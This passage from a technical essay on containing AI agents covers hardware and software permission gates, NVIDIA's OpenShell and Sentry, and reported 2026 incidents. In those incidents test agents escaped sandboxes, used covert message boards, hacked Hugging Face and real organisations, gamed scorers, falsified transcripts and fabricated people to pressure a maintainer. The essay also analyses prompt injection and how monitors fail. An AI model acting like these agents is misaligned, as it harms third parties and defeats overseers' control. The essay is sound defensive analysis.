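Even a perfect meter would miss many harms, because it measures how much computing an agent uses, not what the agent does with it. If one agent uses a million tokens to summarise maintenance reports and another uses a million to write fraudulent emails, their meter readings could be identical. A small budget limits how many emails the second agent can write, but one short message may be enough to persuade an engineer to close the wrong valve. Chandra and colleagues restrict their scheme to agents whose effects are reversible and grow with the computing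 they use. They consider it a good fit for an agent that allocates electricity, where people can see whether the grid stayed up, and they exclude catastrophic harm.

If the pump company ran its reader agent on chips with 10,000 security blocks each, all with valid licences, the blocks would not stop the agent from obeying a planted instruction to change the pump settings. A harmful tool call uses the same kinds of additions and multiplications as a harmless one. Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only certain model weights or approved workloads. That could keep a stolen or altered model from running but, like attestation, it would not catch prompt injection. Once the authority learned of the incident, it could withhold the next licence, but this would stop all the work on those chips. The blocks control who may use a chip and how much, but a rule about what the agent may do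 with the pump has to be enforced where the model's output becomes a command.

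## Programmable enforcement on separate hardware

An agent's output often becomes a command when it leaves the agent's machine as a network request. The Open Agent Safety Platform (NVIDIA, 2026) adds a check at that point. It launched on 28 September 2026, after several AI companies reported that agents had broken out of their test environments. Its main part, OpenShell, is open-source software that runs agents in restricted workspaces. The other part, Sentry, is an optional design for monitoring and restricting the same agents from a separate processor. Both are programs, so they can enforce far more detailed rules than the pump gate, but they also have the stored values and updates that a fixed circuit leaves out.

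### How OpenShell checks a request

NVIDIA (2026) describes four components:

- The sandbox contains the agent and limits which files and processes it can reach.
- The supervisor runs outside the sandbox and checks the agent's outgoing requests against a policy.
- The gateway starts and stops sandboxes and manages their policies.
- The policy prover checks whether a policy stays within a ceiling that the organisation has set.

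Suppose the pump company keeps its settings in a repository on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and its reader agent may read the repository but not change it. The sandbox lets the agent reach the network only through the supervisor. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the supervisor can allow reads from a service while blocking writes to it. For ordinary web requests, it can often tell them apart by the method, since GET normally reads and PUT writes. GraphQL, a query language that GitHub also accepts, is harder because reads and writes usually both arrive as POST requests to the same address. The disk gate had the same problem with the disk command B0. Because the supervisor is a program, it can parse the rest of the request to tell a read from a write.

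The supervisor also keeps the real GitHub access key outside the sandbox and adds it to a request only after the request has passed. An agent that found another route to GitHub would therefore not have a valid key, unless someone had left a copy within its reach.

Agents can ask for more access, and a person or another AI model can review the request. The prover helps the reviewer by looking for an action that the proposed policy permits and the ceiling forbids. For example, if the ceiling allows writes only to the reports repository and the proposed policy allows writes to every repository, the prover can return "write to pump settings" as a counterexample. However, the prover works from a model of each service, so it will miss the problem if the model lists a request as a read but the real service changes data in response.

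### NVIDIA's test of OpenShell

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an adversarial test by NVIDIA. Challenger agents tried to get write access to a protected GitHub repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

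The test is a good reason to put another check behind an AI reviewer. The reviewer made one mistake in 416 decisions, a rate of about 0.24%. If each decision independently carried that risk, an agent that kept asking would have a better-than-even chance of getting at least one wrong approval within about 290 requests.

It is weaker evidence that OpenShell is hard to defeat. The proposal was malformed, so its rejection doesn't show what would have happened to a well-formed proposal that the reviewer had wrongly approved. The agents also had only a few hours and one kind of target. The test covered only OpenShell, so it provides no evidence about Sentry.

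Before OpenShell launched, the security company Trend Micro criticised it on the basis of its design rather than a test. It complained that OpenShell didn't inspect messages sent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. NVIDIA now lists MCP among the formats the supervisor can check. Trend Micro also objected that OpenShell can't stop a compromised agent from passing bad data or instructions to other agents. Checking MCP requests only partly addresses this problem, because a permitted message can still contain a planted instruction.

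### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

OpenShell relies on the operating system to keep the agent in its sandbox. So does another software check, which Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, designed to authorise each of an agent's consequential actions. They require four properties of any such control:

1. It runs in a separate process, and the agent can't change its code, settings or stored data.
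2. Every consequential action has to pass it first, because the deployment provides no other path.
3. If it fails or can't be reached, the action doesn't happen. If it isn't running, the agent doesn't start.
4. Every allowed action leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can verify, using a key that the control itself doesn't hold.

The first two properties closely match Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. Anderson also required the mechanism to be small enough to analyse completely, which isn't among the four properties. The log guards against a control that an attacker has taken over and made to approve everything, because anyone with the policy, the requests and the operator's public key can recompute what each decision should have been.

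Dobrin and Chmiel argue that in the systems they compare with theirs, the agent's software decides whether to call the check. Their comparison doesn't include OpenShell, which also leaves the agent no network path around its supervisor.

They prove two things about failing closed. For a logical model of the system, the solver Z3 showed that

if gate_ok and fail_closed_config, then allow and not transport_error.

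An action gets through a gate that is set to fail closed only if the kernel allowed it and no communication error occurred. The fail-closed setting is an assumption of the theorem. A second check confirmed that the model also includes a fail-open setting, so anyone who can switch to it can remove the guarantee.

The other proof uses Kani, a tool that checks Rust programs, and covers one function, a circuit breaker in the code that contacts the kernel. After repeated communication failures, the function refuses every action for a while and then lets a single trial request through. Its three states and two yes-or-no inputs give 12 combinations, and Kani verified that it refuses in the four where it should. This amounts to checking a 12-row truth table, much smaller than the pump gate's. Even when the function lets a request through, the kernel still checks whether the policy permits the action.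 Dobrin and Chmiel tested that check, the signatures and the log, but did not prove them correct.

Their experience also shows that tests can miss mistakes in a larger program. They first wrote the kernel in Python and then rewrote it in Rust. The two versions gave identical results on 1,000 test requests, except in four fields, such as timestamps, that were expected to differ. After deployment, a more thorough daily comparison found nine differences on its first run, including some in the decisions themselves.

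To test whether an AI system could escape, Dobrin and Chmiel attacked a copy of their own production system, in which an AI program modifies its own components. An adversary they built attempted 1,000 modifications. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted the protected core and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. It refused another 300 while the operator's kill switch was on. In a separate campaign of 6,240 requests, no attack succeeded.

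All 704 refusals came from one rule, which requires special authorisation for changes to the core, so these counts are less impressive than they look. Dobrin and Chmiel treat the results as evidence only about the kinds of attack they tried, and they had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack the system. They also assumed, without testing, that the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the program that stores the policy.

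Dobrin and Chmiel make a more basic assumption, that the host, the machine on which the agent runs, can be trusted. A compromised operating system would break this assumption. If the kernel runs on the host as a separate process, an attacker with full control of the operating system can read and change its memory, as with any other process on the machine. The attacker can then turn the kernel's "deny" into "allow", or carry out the action without going through the kernel.

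The log would help only partly. The attacker couldn't forge the operator's signature, so a falsified history would fail an outside check. But an action that bypassed the kernel would leave no entry. A background program looks for actions that skipped the normal path, but it would have to run on a machine the attacker didn't control.

### Moving the check off the host

NVIDIA's Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU), which is essentially a network card with its own processors and memory. In NVIDIA's (2026) design, agents run on the server's main processor, and BlueField-4 sits on the only path from the server to the AI model. An attacker who controls the host could still send any request, but changing Sentry's check would take a separate attack on the DPU.

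Agents normally query the model for the next action after each step, so cutting the link between agent and model prevents new decisions. Cutting the link would not by itself stop a program an agent had already started on the host.

Sentry inspects the traffic in both directions with a gateway called DOCA Tower. It also reads the host's memory. Lockwood, a technology commentator, attributes this to a component called DOCA Argus. Reading the memory is useful because a compromised host could send the model an ordinary conversation while doing something else. Because memory contains only numbers, Sentry needs a description of how the host's software arranges its data before it can recognise a suspicious program there.

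The enforcement hardware is separate from the host, but it is a computer with firmware, programs and mutable state, not a fixed circuit. NVIDIA describes the enforcement as being "in silicon", but also calls Sentry a security software framework. Sentry's gateway is built on Envoy, a widely used open-source program for forwarding and filtering traffic. NVIDIA also refers to "larger policy and telemetry datasets" on BlueField-4, meaning stored rules and records of activity.

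Tetrate, which sells Envoy-based products, tested Envoy on the previous-generation card, a BlueField-3 with 16 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and the Ubuntu operating system. The card's hardware handled encryption, but the rules about web requests ran as ordinary software on the cores. If Sentry is set up similarly, a flaw in Envoy or the card's operating system could let an attacker change the check.

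According to an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA published with its description of Sentry, specialised AI models also classify agents' messages to detect changes in behaviour. These models may catch attacks that no one wrote a rule for, but they can be wrong, and nobody can test them on every possible message.

NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* noted that few details of this were available. BlueField-4 has an 800-gigabit network interface, which could carry 500 megabytes in 5 milliseconds, so a quarantine that starts only after Sentry detects a leak may come too late to protect a secret file. Holding each request until the check is complete would prevent the leak if the check recognised it.

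### What a device on the wire can see

Most web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS. As NVIDIA's *TLS Offload* explains, the two ends begin with a handshake, where they exchange random numbers and certificates and agree on keys. They then use the keys to encrypt what they send. A device between them without the keys can see the network addresses, the amount of data and its timing. It could restrict the pump company's agent to GitHub's servers, but it couldn't tell whether a request would read the settings or change them.

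IPsec, another encryption system, can hide the destination as well. NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v2.2.0* describes two modes. In transport mode, IPsec encrypts each packet's contents but leaves its destination visible. In tunnel mode, it encrypts the whole packet, including its original address, and puts it inside a new packet addressed to a router at the far end. A device along the route can then see which router will receive the packet, but not which service it is meant for.

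A DPU can read encrypted traffic by acting as one end of the connection. It decrypts the agent's request, checks it, and sends it on through a second encrypted connection. According to NVIDIA's AI-generated summary, DOCA Tower works this way. The agent's machine normally has to accept the DPU's certificate in place of the real service's. Because the DPU then handles every prompt and reply in readable form, the secrecy of this data depends partly on the DPU, and the DPU becomes an attractive target for data thieves.

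A network card can also read the contents if it does the encrypting. In the setup NVIDIA's TLS guide focuses on, host software handles the handshake and the card then encrypts the data. But a compromised host could encrypt a stolen file before giving it to the card. The DPU might still find the unencrypted file in the host's memory, if it reads the right part at the right time. Failing that, the DPU can block data it can't read. An agent might still hide a secret in ordinary-looking text, as Lampson's dishonest program could hide one in a bill.

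A combinational gate can't complete a TLS handshake, because it has nowhere to store the new keys for each connection. It therefore has to sit after the component that decrypts the traffic, which makes that component part of the trusted computing base. Encryption is less of a problem on a disk cable. Disk encryption software normally encrypts the data in each sector but not the read and write commands, so the disk gate would work unchanged.

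### Running a script in simulation first

Decrypting a request doesn't help a gate much if the request contains a program, because the gate would still have to predict what the program will do. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in a physics laboratory, as described in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. They used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to write and run control scripts for experiments on trapped ions (charged atoms or molecules held in place by electric fields). A bad script could damage the equipment.

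A program called the safety filter sits between the agent and the laboratory's control system. It requires a token for every call, tied to the call's exact contents. The filter issues tokens for scripts automatically, and each of these works only once:

1. It scans the script for forbidden constructs, such as commands to the computer's operating system.
2. It runs the script on a separate computer, where software models take the place of the real devices. This produces a trace, a list of every hardware operation that the script would perform.
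3. It compares each operation with preset limits for that device, such as a maximum voltage.
4. If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues a token. If one is outside, it blocks the script. If the script uses a device with no preset limits, the filter blocks it and refers it to a person.

Suppose a script raises a laser's control signal from 0% to 99% of full strength in steps of one percentage point, and the limit is 80%. The trace shows that the signal would reach 81%, so the filter rejects the script before the laser receives anything. A fixed circuit on the laser's control wires could compare each value with the limit, but it would pass the first 81 values and block only the remaining 19. Stopping partway may be harmless with a laser, but it is dangerous in some procedures. Simulation can check the whole sequence in advance, and it works with programs that nobody could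 list in a truth table.

It can also miss operations that the fixed circuit would catch. Some scripts decide what to do next from a measurement, and the simulated detector always reports zero photons. If a script sets the laser to 95% whenever the detector counts more than ten photons, the trace won't include that step. The filter's scan looks for such conditions, but a script can express them in ways the scan doesn't detect. Simulating every possibility becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no measurements give about a million paths. The fixed comparison would block the 95% signal on every path because it checks the value that actually arrives.

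Wang and colleagues' calibration scripts avoided this problem by fixing all their hardware operations before reading any measurement. The researchers attacked the filter with 1,932 scripts to map its limits. They do not claim that it could withstand a determined attacker. During the initial deployment, they kept a separate route that bypassed it. They protected the oven that supplies atoms to the trap more simply, by giving the agent no interface to it, so the filter needs no rule about the oven.

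### Fixed and programmable checks compared

The table compares the pump gate, with its role wires soldered, with the two kinds of programmable check.

| | Pump gate | Software on the agent's machine | Software on a DPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it can enforce | Fixed combinations of role, operation and resource | Rules about the contents and history of requests | The same, for activity the DPU can observe |
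| Changing a rule | Replace the circuit | Load a new policy | Load a new policy |
| What must work correctly | Gate, decoder, switch and wiring | The checking program and the host's operating system | The checking program and the DPU's operating system and firmware |
| Withdrawing a permission | Disconnect the agent | Change the policy remotely | Change the policy or quarantine the agent remotely |

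A programmable check can keep the spending counter or the "seen" bit that the pump gate lacks. It can also parse GraphQL or, like the safety filter, run a simulation. It still can't do what Schneider showed to be impossible for any monitor that only watches and stops a program. It may also be slower than a few layers of logic gates, which respond in nanoseconds. When 20 clients at a time sent requests to Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel, the slowest 1% of requests took about half a second or longer, although the kernel met a limit of 10 milliseconds on its production machine.

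Updates can fix mistakes. OpenShell was at version 0.1.0 when NVIDIA launched the platform. According to *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in Agent Security Index's online directory, version 0.1.6 followed on 27 October 2026 and prevented gateways from starting without authentication set up. Version 0.1.7, a week later, replaced software components that had known vulnerabilities. But every new version can also introduce mistakes, and the update process needs protection, as with the guarantee processor on an AI chip.

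Policy changes carry a similar risk. In Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel, an empty list of rules for a path allows everything on that path, so deleting rules can give an agent more access. The kernel therefore restricts who may make such a change. In the pump gate, removing a role's expression can only take permissions away.

Fixed logic has its clearest advantage in the trusted computing base. A 256-row test covers all of the pump gate's logic, whereas the proofs about the safety kernel leave most of its program to ordinary testing. Moving a program to a DPU prevents the host's operating system from subverting the check, but it doesn't make the program any smaller.

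Programmable checks are much better for revocation, because an administrator can withdraw one agent's access in seconds without disturbing the others. But old approvals may remain stored. Wang and colleagues' filter stores a record of each script that passes, so that it doesn't have to simulate an identical script again, and these records don't expire. If an operator lowers a voltage limit from 10 to 5, a script approved at 8 can still run until the operator deletes its record. Credentials that expire after a few minutes reduce this problem. HashiCorp's Vault, one of the products that work with OpenShell, can issue them.

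The pump company could put both kinds of check in series:

allow = fixed_allow and programmable_allow.

The programmable check would handle spending limits, temporary permissions and revocation, and the fixed gate would block any command that no agent should ever send, such as a write to the pump settings. An attacker who took over the programmable check could set programmable_allow to 1 for every request, but the fixed gate would still block the write. The attacker could also set programmable_allow to 0 and stop all the agents' work, so an engineer would need another way to control the pump.

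## What permission checks cannot show about behaviour

With a fixed gate and a programmable check in series, the pump company could be fairly sure that its agents stayed within their permissions, but it would still not know what they would do with them. Between April and July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during security tests run by or for OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The published accounts give enough detail to consider which of these attacks a gate would have stopped.

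### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact agents working on other tasks, but it could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. OpenAI reports that in May, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other notes on this service, using the credentials they had been given for fetching packages. OpenAI removed those credentials and rebuilt the service in early July, but agents soon found another way to leave notes. They also exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet, where they found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on dozens of its servers and copy private data.

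Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools to analyse it, and they warn that these tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted.

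OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

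AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

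### Where a gate would have helped

Permissions can fail to prevent an attack because there is no check on the path the attack takes, because a permission is broader than the task requires, or because an agent uses a permission it does need for a harmful purpose. The table sorts the main events by these causes. The sorting is an interpretation of the published accounts, and the last column is inference.

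| Event | Why permissions did not prevent it | Would a fixed gate have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package service | Unchecked path | Yes, if placed on the service's outside connection |
| Claude reached real organisations from the test machines | Unchecked path | Yes, if someone had thought to install one |
| AISI's agents targeted real people online | Permission too wide | Only with a narrower policy |
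| OpenAI's agents left each other notes | Permitted action, harmful use | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials | Permitted action, harmful use | Not at Hugging Face, where the credentials were valid |

At OpenAI, whether a gate could have stopped the agents' requests would have depended on where it was placed. A gate on each sandbox's connection that allowed traffic only to the package service would have passed the requests, because they went to that service, which then forwarded them to the internet. A gate on the service's own outside connection could have blocked all traffic there if OpenAI had copied in all the necessary packages beforehand. Some research systems also had a separate service for viewing web pages, which agents misused in May, so its connection would have needed a gate too.

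On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over a group of OpenAI's research computers and created new network entry points, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI has since added controls to stop its research systems from changing their own network boundaries. A fixed circuit would have had one advantage over a software firewall, because an administrator account can't rewire it. However, these entry points were in a public cloud, where customers can't normally attach their own devices to the cables.

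Unplugging a cable would have been enough to keep the machines in Anthropic's tests offline. But neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online, so neither had a reason to look for a missing gate. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

A gate that enforced AISI's policy correctly would have let the agents' traffic through, since the policy allowed internet access. AISI could instead have copied the necessary tools into the test environment and blocked the rest of the internet, though this would have made the test somewhat less realistic. A rule that allowed downloads from GitHub but not comments or code submissions would be harder to enforce in network traffic, because the gate would need access to the decrypted requests. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations and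 is now adding them to evaluations of this kind.

Wijk and colleagues found that in July, OpenAI's agents could exchange notes on the main message board with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The notes were a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, and a gate that checked only those permissions would have allowed them. Giving each agent its own copy of the package service would have removed the shared space, but that is a change to the system around the gate.

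### The confused deputy

An agent can also use its own valid rights to do harm because someone else has told it to. Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, described this problem in 1988 and called it the confused deputy. His example was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

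The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's rights and correctly allowed the write. The compiler was a deputy for both the company and the user, and it used the company's authority to carry out the user's request.

Agent B at the pump company can fail in the same way. It is an operator, so it is allowed to stop the motor. Suppose an attacker plants a sentence in a maintenance report saying that the pump must stop at once for an inspection. Agent B follows the instruction and sends 10 100 011, the code for an operator stopping the motor. This is one of the 13 permitted combinations, so the gate passes it. The role wires carry 10 throughout, and the gate preserves the role as the proof guarantees. The pump stops, and the basin it was draining floods.

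The package service in the Hugging Face incident is the closest parallel to Hardy's example in the published accounts, although the comparison is an inference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the service had internet access only for downloading packages, and that agents made it send other requests for them. The agents exploited a software flaw, whereas Hardy's user only had to supply a file name.

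Agents also took instructions from each other. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but recognised that this might be wrong and paused. Another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no authority over the first, but OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents.

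Hardy's remedy was the capability, which combines the name of a resource with the right to use it, as CHERI's pointers do. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it. Under the same rule, Agent B would act on a sentence only with the rights of the person who wrote it. An attacker who can add text to a report has no right to stop the motor, so the planted sentence would have no effect.

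The difficulty is working out which sentence led to an action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a language model processes trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens, with no built-in separation. An engineer could add a ninth wire to the pump gate to indicate that the site engineer asked for the action, but some component would have to set that wire correctly. A physical button would be more reliable, but the site engineer would then have to approve every stop and might approve a false one after reading the same report.

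### The same bits for different purposes

Agent B sends the same eight bits in a harmful request to stop the pump as it does when the site engineer has asked it to stop the pump, so a combinational gate has to give both requests the same answer. Adding wires helps only if their values differ between the two requests. If the agent supplies the reason for its request, an agent under an attacker's influence can supply a false one.

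Some designers choose this limit deliberately. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) presents a software check that converts each proposed action into a standard form and guarantees the same decision whenever the action, the policy and the system's state are the same. For example, an email with the subject "hi" and the text "ok" could accept a lunch invitation or approve a fraudulent invoice. If the system's recorded state is the same in both cases, the check must make the same decision.

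Fatmi places "intent correctness, semantic interpretation, and agent cognition" outside the scope of the design and argues that trying to enforce them would undermine the design's guarantees. This is partly a choice about scope. An engineer could also build a classifier that gives repeatable answers about an agent's purpose, but those answers would still be guesses.

The tests at OpenAI contained an even clearer case of identical bits. To prove that it had broken into a program, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data hidden behind the program's defences. The agents soon worked out how to compute the flags without breaking in, and a computed flag is identical to a captured one. The agents assumed that the scorer would check their records for how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.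 OpenAI says its scorer did not check the method, so the attack did not raise the agents' test scores.

Even perfect knowledge of an agent's purpose would not always reveal whether an action was harmful. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during what it took to be an exercise. Early in the run, it reasoned that the attack would be real if the internet connection was real, but it then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems. Had the model been in a simulation, it could have published the same package for the same purpose without harming anyone. Anthropic concludes that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation.

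Better evidence of purpose can come from an agent's written reasoning, which a gate on a cable doesn't receive. One agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "potentially outside intended scope". OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But monitors depend on accurate records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders use.

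### Rice's theorem

The pump company might try to avoid these problems by analysing the agent before it runs. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits this kind of analysis. It applies to properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

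The reason is easiest to see with an example. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that can tell whether any program will ever write to the pump settings file:

1. Take any program M that never touches the file.
2. Build a new program that runs M and, if M finishes, writes to the file.
3. Ask the checker whether the new program will ever write to the file.

The answer is "yes" exactly when M finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's proof about changing permissions uses the same kind of argument.

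*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) applies the theorem to AI agents. Whether an agent will stay within its refund limit is a question about a program's behaviour, so no analysis can answer it in advance for every possible agent. McCann, of the company Mashin, therefore proposes a programming language in which programs can only request actions, by producing "intents" that record the action, its target and its details. A separate program allows or denies each intent, or refers it to someone with the authority to decide, and records the decision.

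Rice's theorem doesn't rule out checking a single proposed action, because the check doesn't have to predict the agent's behaviour. The record is finite, and McCann permits only rules that always reach an answer. The pump gate, for example, can block a write to the settings file without anyone knowing whether the agent will ever request one. A prediction would have to cover everything the agent might do, for every possible input and however long it ran.

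McCann acknowledges that it is trivial to say such checks always finish. It is harder to design a system in which every action must pass one. Machine-checked proofs show that no action can bypass the checks in McCann's model of the language. On a real computer, the guarantee also depends on the software that runs the language and on everything that software runs on.

"Intent" in this design means the proposed action and its context, not the agent's reason for proposing it. A request to refund $50 to a customer can contain the same data whether the customer returned a faulty product or deceived the agent. The design also can't predict what a script will do when an agent asks to run it, so each of the script's actions would have to pass the check separately.

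Rice's theorem, like the theorem about changing permissions, still allows proofs about particular cases, and VRASED gives one for a small circuit and its trusted code. Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle someone could examine every state they can reach. For language models, the number of cases makes this impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of only ten tokens.

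### Enforcing the wrong policy

Checking each action is only useful if the policy is right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the policy's correctness as a separate requirement, because enforcing a policy doesn't establish that it expresses what users wanted or what the system's security needs. How to verify that a policy meets this requirement is still an open research problem.

Part of the difficulty is that an agent has no fixed job. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task may change as the work goes on. If the site engineer asks Agent B to "sort out the problem with the pump", someone has to decide whether that includes stopping the motor. Withholding permission to stop the motor may prevent the repair, but granting it allows the planted sentence to work.

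Suppose the company wants no agent to stop the motor while the basin is filling, but its policy only restricts stop commands to operators. The gate could pass the full 256-row test and still let an operator stop the motor while the basin is filling. To enforce the rule the company wanted, the gate needs another input, such as a signal from a water-level sensor.

A policy can also become wrong without anyone changing it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Hardwiring the policy would make this worse, and even with a programmable check, someone has to notice that the policy is out of date.

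### What a log of blocked requests shows

Suppose the company logs every request the gate blocks, and the log shows that the reader agent has tried to write to the settings file a thousand times. Something is clearly wrong, but the log doesn't show the cause. A software bug, a planted instruction or an agent deliberately looking for a weakness could each produce the same thousand entries of 01 010 010.

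A log with no blocked requests is only weak evidence that an agent is behaving well. In Anthropic's and AISI's tests, the network let the agents reach real targets, so a log of blocked connections could have left out the most serious actions. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

When a security tool raises an alarm, someone still has to interpret it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents in such a test are supposed to look for weaknesses, which may have made it harder to recognise that these agents had gone too far, although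 OpenAI doesn't give this as the reason.

### Limiting damage without knowing the purpose

Defenders of permission checks can reply that the checks don't depend on identifying the agent's purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets the goal of preventing prohibited actions whether an attacker has manipulated the model, the model has made a mistake, or it is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. If the settings file must not change, a gate that blocks every write to it protects it in all three cases.

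In Anthropic's incidents, the three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Mythos 5 concluded again that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. But a device that blocked the internet connection would have protected the three organisations from all three models, without anyone having to predict which would stop.

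One permission limit did hold during the attack on Hugging Face. An agent obtained temporary credentials for a single production machine and could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems denied its attempts to list resources more widely and to read stored secrets. The systems did not have to detect an attack to deny these requests. Other agents gained much wider access by other routes, so the limit restricted what one set of credentials could do but did not contain the attack as a whole.

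Improving the model's behaviour also reduces the risk, but does not eliminate it. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and agent software it uses in its Codex product could reduce agents' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. If participation in the attack had fallen in proportion, up to seven agents would have joined instead of about 700. One of them might still have found a way out and told the others. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' concern that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents either as agents become more capable.

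To use the gate well, the pump company can assume that Agent B will misuse its five permissions and work out what harm it could do. Agent B could write false reports, put the pump settings in those reports, start or stop the motor at the worst possible moment, or switch it on and off until the motor burned out. The company can fit a timer that limits how often the motor starts, and a water-level switch that keeps the pump running when the basin is nearly full. Both devices work regardless of why Agent B sent a command. The company has no equivalent device for false reports, so someone has to check them against the pump itself.
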